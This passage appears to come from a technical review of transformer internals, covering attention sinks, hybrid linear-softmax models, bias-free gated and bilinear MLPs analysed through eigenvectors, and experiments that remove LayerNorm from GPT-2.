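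*Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) comes a little closer to practice by including an MLP-like layer and normalization, though in non-standard forms. In experiments for *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held chosen activations fixed while training transformers on synthetic data. They identified three subcircuits whose interaction produces the sudden drop in the loss, which fits the idea that learning each part depends on the others.

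### Attention sinks

An induction head has nothing to copy when the current token hasn't appeared earlier in the text, but softmax still makes its attention weights sum to one. Trained heads usually put most of the weight on the first token in this case, since every later position can attend to it. Researchers call this an attention sink. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, a head that puts most of its weight there adds almost nothing to the model's computation.

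*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) tests this explanation on a task where a head should act only at a trigger token. It proves that a one-layer softmax model with low loss must attend to a sink from every other position, and in experiments nearly all the attention weight from those positions went to the first token. With ReLU in place of softmax, the weights can all be zero. The ReLU model was about as accurate and put almost no weight on the first token.

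*Softpick* (2025) cites similar evidence from other models, where sinks shrink when researchers remove the normalization and reappear when they restore it. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes a variant that relaxes the normalization by adding 1 to the denominator of softmax. With four tokens that all score −5, ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.25, while the variant gives each 0.0066, so the head is practically off.

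Softmax attention weights must sum to one, which creates the need for a sink, but the data affect how strongly one forms. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with induction heads, changing the task's symbols typically led to fewer sinks. Linear attention without normalization doesn't need a sink because its scores can all be zero. Theories that replace softmax with it therefore can't explain the sinks that appear in most well-trained transformers.

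### Hybrid language models

Several recent language models combine both kinds of attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5 has three linear layers for every softmax layer, and that the Granite 4.0 hybrids in the study have four softmax layers out of 40. The paper counts Granite's Mamba-2 layers as linear attention. The usual reason for keeping some softmax layers is that they preserve retrieval and precise matching, though they use more memory and computation (*Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, 2026).

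Hybrids do use their softmax layers this way. Bick and colleagues disabled the aggregating role of nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B, which has six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on knowledge tests stayed at about 70%.

The linear layers also contribute to retrieval. Zeng and colleagues gave models a dictionary of eight key-value pairs, such as mango=wood, and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 layers, the answer first became readable at the twentieth, a softmax layer. The three linear layers just before it determined which value that layer retrieved. When the researchers copied these linear layers' output at the last position from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, the model gave the first key's value 99% of the time. Copying only their recurrent state worked equally well. The copying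 mainly altered the softmax layer's query and left its attention keys almost unchanged.

This division of labour seems common to different designs. Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding layers in a small Granite model with those of a small Qwen model, using a fitted linear map to translate between them. Accuracy was 92%, compared with 1% when they removed the layers. In the larger Qwen3.5-9B, removing the layers left accuracy at 100% because later softmax layers compensated.

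These results don't show that the lookup requires softmax. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a linear layer to recall thousands of pairs, far more than the eight in this task, so memory limits can't explain why the hybrids use their softmax layers for the lookup. A more likely reason is that softmax layers learn to select a single item more easily, and once a few of them do it well, learning it in the linear layers too would do little to reduce the loss.

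## Bias terms, gated layers and normalization in language models

The standard architecture has moved towards some of the simplifications that theorists make to it. Many current language models omit most or all bias terms. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes open models without any, and *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) and *Command A* (2025) report the same choice and give more stable training as the reason. *m3BERT* (2026) presents a text encoder that omits them from attention layers and MLPs because they add computation but improve performance little.

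The MLPs have changed too. All four designs use SwiGLU, a gated layer that multiplies two linear maps of its input:

MLP(x) = W_down [SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x], where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. According to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU is the most widely adopted gated layer in modern language models, including Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. Researchers also use it as a default when they study something else, as in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) and *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), whose models all have bias-free SwiGLU layers.

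Normalization, by contrast, has increased in language models. OLMo 2 and the models in *Instella* (2025) normalize queries and keys, as well as the vectors that theorists usually leave unnormalized.

When a gated neuron's gate preactivation z is large and positive, SiLU(z) is close to z, so the neuron's activity is nearly the product of two weighted sums of the inputs. The activity is therefore approximately quadratic in the inputs, whereas an active ReLU neuron's is linear. When z is large and negative, the gated neuron's activity is close to zero.

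### What a bias-free gated layer can compute

SiLU satisfies SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z, as do ReLU and GELU. If hidden neuron h has gate weights gₕ, up weights uₕ and output weight cₕ, one output of the layer is

f(x) = Σₕ cₕ SiLU(gₕ·x)(uₕ·x),

and the identity gives

f(x) + f(−x) = Σₕ cₕ (gₕ·x)(uₕ·x).

The right-hand side is a quadratic form. In a two-layer bias-free ReLU network, the odd part of the function must be linear. In a bias-free gated layer, the even part must be quadratic, but the odd part can be nonlinear.

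On the four cubes from the section on bias terms, a bias-free ReLU network of any depth could do no better than the line 3.4x. Two bias-free gated neurons, with gate weights 0.1 and −0.1, up weights 1 and output weights 200, give 0.999 at x = 1 and 7.97 at x = 2, where the targets are 1 and 8. Gated neurons fit fourth powers less well. With targets 16, 1, 1 and 16 at the same four inputs, no number of these neurons can improve on 3.8x², which gives 3.8 at x = ±1 and 15.3 at x = ±2.

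Curved pieces also fit smooth functions with fewer neurons. Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, shows that for functions of one input, doubling the number of neurons, n, can divide the error of a ReLU network by four and that of a gated network by eight. The measured errors fell as n^(−2.13) and n^(−3.08), close to the predicted powers of −2 and −3. The advantage shrank with more inputs and disappeared on a dataset of California house prices. Queiruga's construction needs bias terms to place the bends between pieces, so it does not apply directly to bias-free layers.

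*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) analyzes two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs and finds that, under its conditions, plain ReLU networks train faster than gated ReLU networks at first but slower later.

### Constants without bias terms

A language model can learn the equivalent of bias terms even if its architecture has none. Each MLP in a transformer receives a vector produced by the embedding and earlier layers. If one coordinate of that vector always equals 1, the MLP's weights on that coordinate act as biases. Training could produce such a coordinate by adding the same vector to every embedding. The half-speed theorem would then not apply to the network, just as it does not apply when bias-free theory includes a constant extra input.

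Normalization breaks the scaling rule f(ax) = a f(x). Most recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, so the MLP's output doesn't double. RMSNorm alone restricts the MLP further, because the one-entry inputs 1 and 2 both become 1. Adding a constant coordinate of 1 keeps them distinct, because (1, 1) remains (1, 1) while (2, 1) becomes about (1.26, 0.63).

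Trained models produce nearly constant vectors at some positions. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) examined seven Llama and Qwen models. In each, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary had a few enormous values in their vectors when placed at the start of a text. These values dominate the vector, so after normalization the later layers receive almost the same vector whatever the first token is. Sun and colleagues say these vectors act as implicit parameters, which attention heads use to form sinks. The effect is limited to the first token and some delimiters, such as full stops, so it doesn't show that every position carries a constant.

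### Reading a bilinear layer from its weights

If SiLU is removed from a gated layer, what remains is a bilinear layer, W_down [(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)]. Any chosen output is then

Σₕ cₕ (gₕ·x)(uₕ·x) = xᵀBx, where B = Σₕ cₕ gₕuₕᵀ.

Since both sides of B meet the same x, swapping rows and columns changes nothing, and one can replace B with the symmetric matrix Q = ½(B + Bᵀ). A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors eᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ, so the output is

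xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (eᵢ·x)².

This is exact for every input. Each output has one such matrix, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that together these matrices describe the whole layer. The matrix for a single neuron that computes x₁x₂ has eigenvalues ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). These give the same difference of two squares that quadratic neurons use to compute a product.

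Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, applied eigenvector analysis to image classifiers and small language models. In a handwritten-digit classifier, the leading eigenvectors for the digit 5 picked out its top stroke and its lower curve. The top eigenvectors of separately trained networks had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit preserved almost all the accuracy.

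In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues examined an output feature that responds to words like "not" and makes positive words more likely to come next. Its matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Such a pair, nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, is the pattern of a product, and the feature responded only when both a negation and a negative sentiment were present. Activations computed from the two eigenvectors alone correlated at 0.66 with the true ones. They acknowledge that they hand-picked this example.

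A more systematic test used features from sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. When a feature was active, a single eigenvector predicted its strength with an average correlation of about 0.65. But this figure depends on the dictionary. In one experiment with two eigenvectors, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but hardly changed the reconstruction error.

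The eigenvectors depend only on the function, so rotating or splitting neurons can't change them. They are also perpendicular by construction, but the concepts a model uses need not be. In deep models, the method still needs meaningful output directions, which usually come from data.

Bias terms mattered in one image task, where the network had to output "true" if an image resembled either a particular 1 or its photographic negative. This task requires a threshold, and without bias terms the network approximated the threshold with quadratic terms that did not generalize. Elsewhere, Pearce and colleagues left bias terms out and saw no harm.

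### The cost of removing the gate's nonlinearity

Pearce and colleagues trained the six-layer story model with three kinds of MLP. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers, 1.332 with ReLU gates and 1.321 with SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to match the bilinear model. But the bilinear layers ran faster, so when all three models trained for the same length of time, their losses were nearly equal, at 1.337, 1.337 and 1.336.

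*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* later tested models of about 500 million parameters. It reports that bilinear and SwiGLU layers needed practically the same amount of training to reach a loss of 3.0 on web text. Also replacing softmax attention with the product of two linear attention patterns increased the training data needed by about 4%. The author estimates that the true difference could be anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better, partly because the new attention had more parameters. Smaller models with these replacements did much worse, possibly because the training settings suited softmax attention at that size. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) also describes transformers built from bilinear parts as comparable to standard ones on language tasks.

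Pearce and colleagues also removed the nonlinearity from an already trained model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. They wrote the gate as z/(1 + e^(−βz)) and lowered β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens, which turned the gate into z/2. After another 280 million tokens, the loss was about 0.05 higher than in a control with the usual gate, and the gap was still closing.

### Do standard layers have the same features?

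These comparisons concern losses, so the evidence that standard layers learn the same features is indirect. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, calculated the best quadratic approximation to a one-layer ReLU network trained on handwritten digits. The approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs, and its leading eigenvector for the digit 3 came to resemble a 3 during training.

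They also identified the directions that mattered most to a linear approximation and removed them from the images. Removing four reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing ten left it close to chance, although people could still read the digits. This shows that the approximation captures features the network relies on, but the test used its linear part, not the quadratic eigenvectors. The 95% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a quadratic approximation captures nearly all of a ReLU neuron's variance on Gaussian inputs, whatever the network has learned.

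For gated layers, the identity above gives a more direct link. The outputs at x and −x add up to the bilinear version's output, so at least one of them is at least half as large as that output. The blogger guydar's *Appendix to "Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc."* reaches the same factor of one half in a theorem about the strongest directions, though the theorem needs arbitrarily long input vectors to hold in full generality. It doesn't rule out other directions that are even stronger in the gated layer.

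The gate can also suppress a neuron's response to one sign of its input. A neuron whose gate and up weights are both 1 outputs 24.8 at x = 5 and 0.17 at x = −5, but its bilinear version outputs 25 at both. Since an eigenvector always responds equally to a pattern and its negative, while a gated layer can respond to only one of them, the layer's features may differ from those the eigenvectors suggest.

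The match is much closer for the tokens with enormous values. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that SiLU hardly changed the gate preactivations of these tokens, so the MLP that creates the values acts as a bilinear layer for them. The matrices for the affected outputs each had one dominant eigenvalue, with nearly the same eigenvector. A token whose vector points along that eigenvector produces large values in all these outputs at once. The effect grows with the square of the alignment, so a tenth of the alignment produces a hundredth of the effect. Here the eigenvectors explain a known behaviour of a standard language model, though only for a few tokens.

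### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

LayerNorm, the normalization in GPT-2, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale and shift. Neighbouring weights can absorb every step except the division, because σ differs from token to token. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) replaces σ with a fixed average.

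Doing this everywhere at once damaged the model beyond repair. Heimersheim instead disabled one normalization at a time and let the model recover between steps, starting with the inputs to the MLPs, then the queries and keys, then the values, and finally the output. The first token and end-of-text markers have much larger σ, so these tokens had a separate constant until near the end. The procedure took about 500 million tokens, or two hours on one GPU. GPT-2 small ended with a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a control fine-tuned the same way with LayerNorm in place.

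In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a penalty that keeps σ similar across positions. The table shows differences from fine-tuned controls. Its last column uses the Pile, a varied text collection, excluding sequences with tokens missing from the fine-tuning data.

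| Model | Web text, control | Web text, no LayerNorm | Difference | Difference, filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.065 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model's average loss rose to 130, although its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. A few sequences with unfamiliar tokens caused nearly all of the increase. LayerNorm therefore contributes little on ordinary text, but it seems to protect the model from extreme errors on unusual text.

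Removing LayerNorm made one interpretability measure exact. Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component contributes to an output score while holding the normalization divisor σ fixed. Suppose the final vector is (3, 4), normalization divides it by its length, and the score is the second coordinate. If one component wrote (3, 0), the score is 4/5 = 0.8 with that component and 4/4 = 1 without it. The component lowers the score by 0.2, but the estimate is zero because it ignores the change in length. For the attention heads of GPT-2 small, the average error was 49% of the average true effect, and it fell to zero without LayerNorm.

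Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, did not improve. Its errors must come mostly from other nonlinearities.

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 medium disabled three neurons in its last MLP, known as confidence neurons. These neurons add roughly the same amount to every output score, which doesn't by itself change the probabilities. But they also lengthen the final vector, so LayerNorm shrinks all the scores and the model becomes less confident. Replacing any of these neurons with its average activity raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. That model was also overconfident. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the disabled neurons are only part of the cause.

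*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) instead phases out the internal normalizations gradually and keeps the final one. Its models' losses are in the same range as those of Baroni and colleagues' models. Keeping the final division should allow confidence neurons to still work, but it makes direct logit attribution inexact.

GPT-2's MLPs are ungated and have bias terms, unlike those in many current models, so the method may be harder to apply to current models. Without normalization, doubling a large input roughly doubles the output of a ReLU or GELU layer, but doubling any input quadruples the output of a bilinear layer.

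### Fine-tuning a part away and training without it

GPT-2 was trained with LayerNorm. Removing it afterwards shows that the finished model can work without it, but not that training without it would have produced a similar model. Heimersheim leaves open whether findings about the altered model apply to the original. To find out what a network would have learned without LayerNorm, researchers have to train it that way from the start, and Baroni and colleagues expect this to work only for small language models.

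Replacing normalization with a substitute makes the experiment possible at a larger scale. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, one with RMSNorm and one with a tanh-like function that acts on each entry separately. The two predicted text about equally well, and the tanh version had no enormous values, but its share of attention sinks was 61%, compared with 46% under RMSNorm. When Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm by fine-tuning, the share of sinks fell from 55% to 45%. The models and the definitions of a sink differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable. However, the fine-tuning result alone would have suggested that sinks depend partly on normalization, whereas the model trained with the tanh-like function produced them in another way.

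The same distinction applies to gates. TinyLlama's extra loss of 0.05 comes partly from converting weights that had adapted to SiLU, so it is a poor estimate of how a bilinear model of that size would perform if trained from scratch. In the small story model, which was trained from scratch, the difference was 0.016.

Neither attention sinks nor enormous first-token values require gated MLPs. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the final loss was 3.82 with ReLU, 3.79 with GELU and 3.73 with SwiGLU, and attention sinks appeared with all three. In Sun and colleagues' larger models, GELU and SwiGLU did equally well, and both developed enormous values in the first token. Models with linear layers in place of the MLPs also developed large values there, but these were smaller and built up gradually over many layers. The quadratic circuit in Llama 2 7B is therefore one way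 to produce such values, and other architectures produce them differently.
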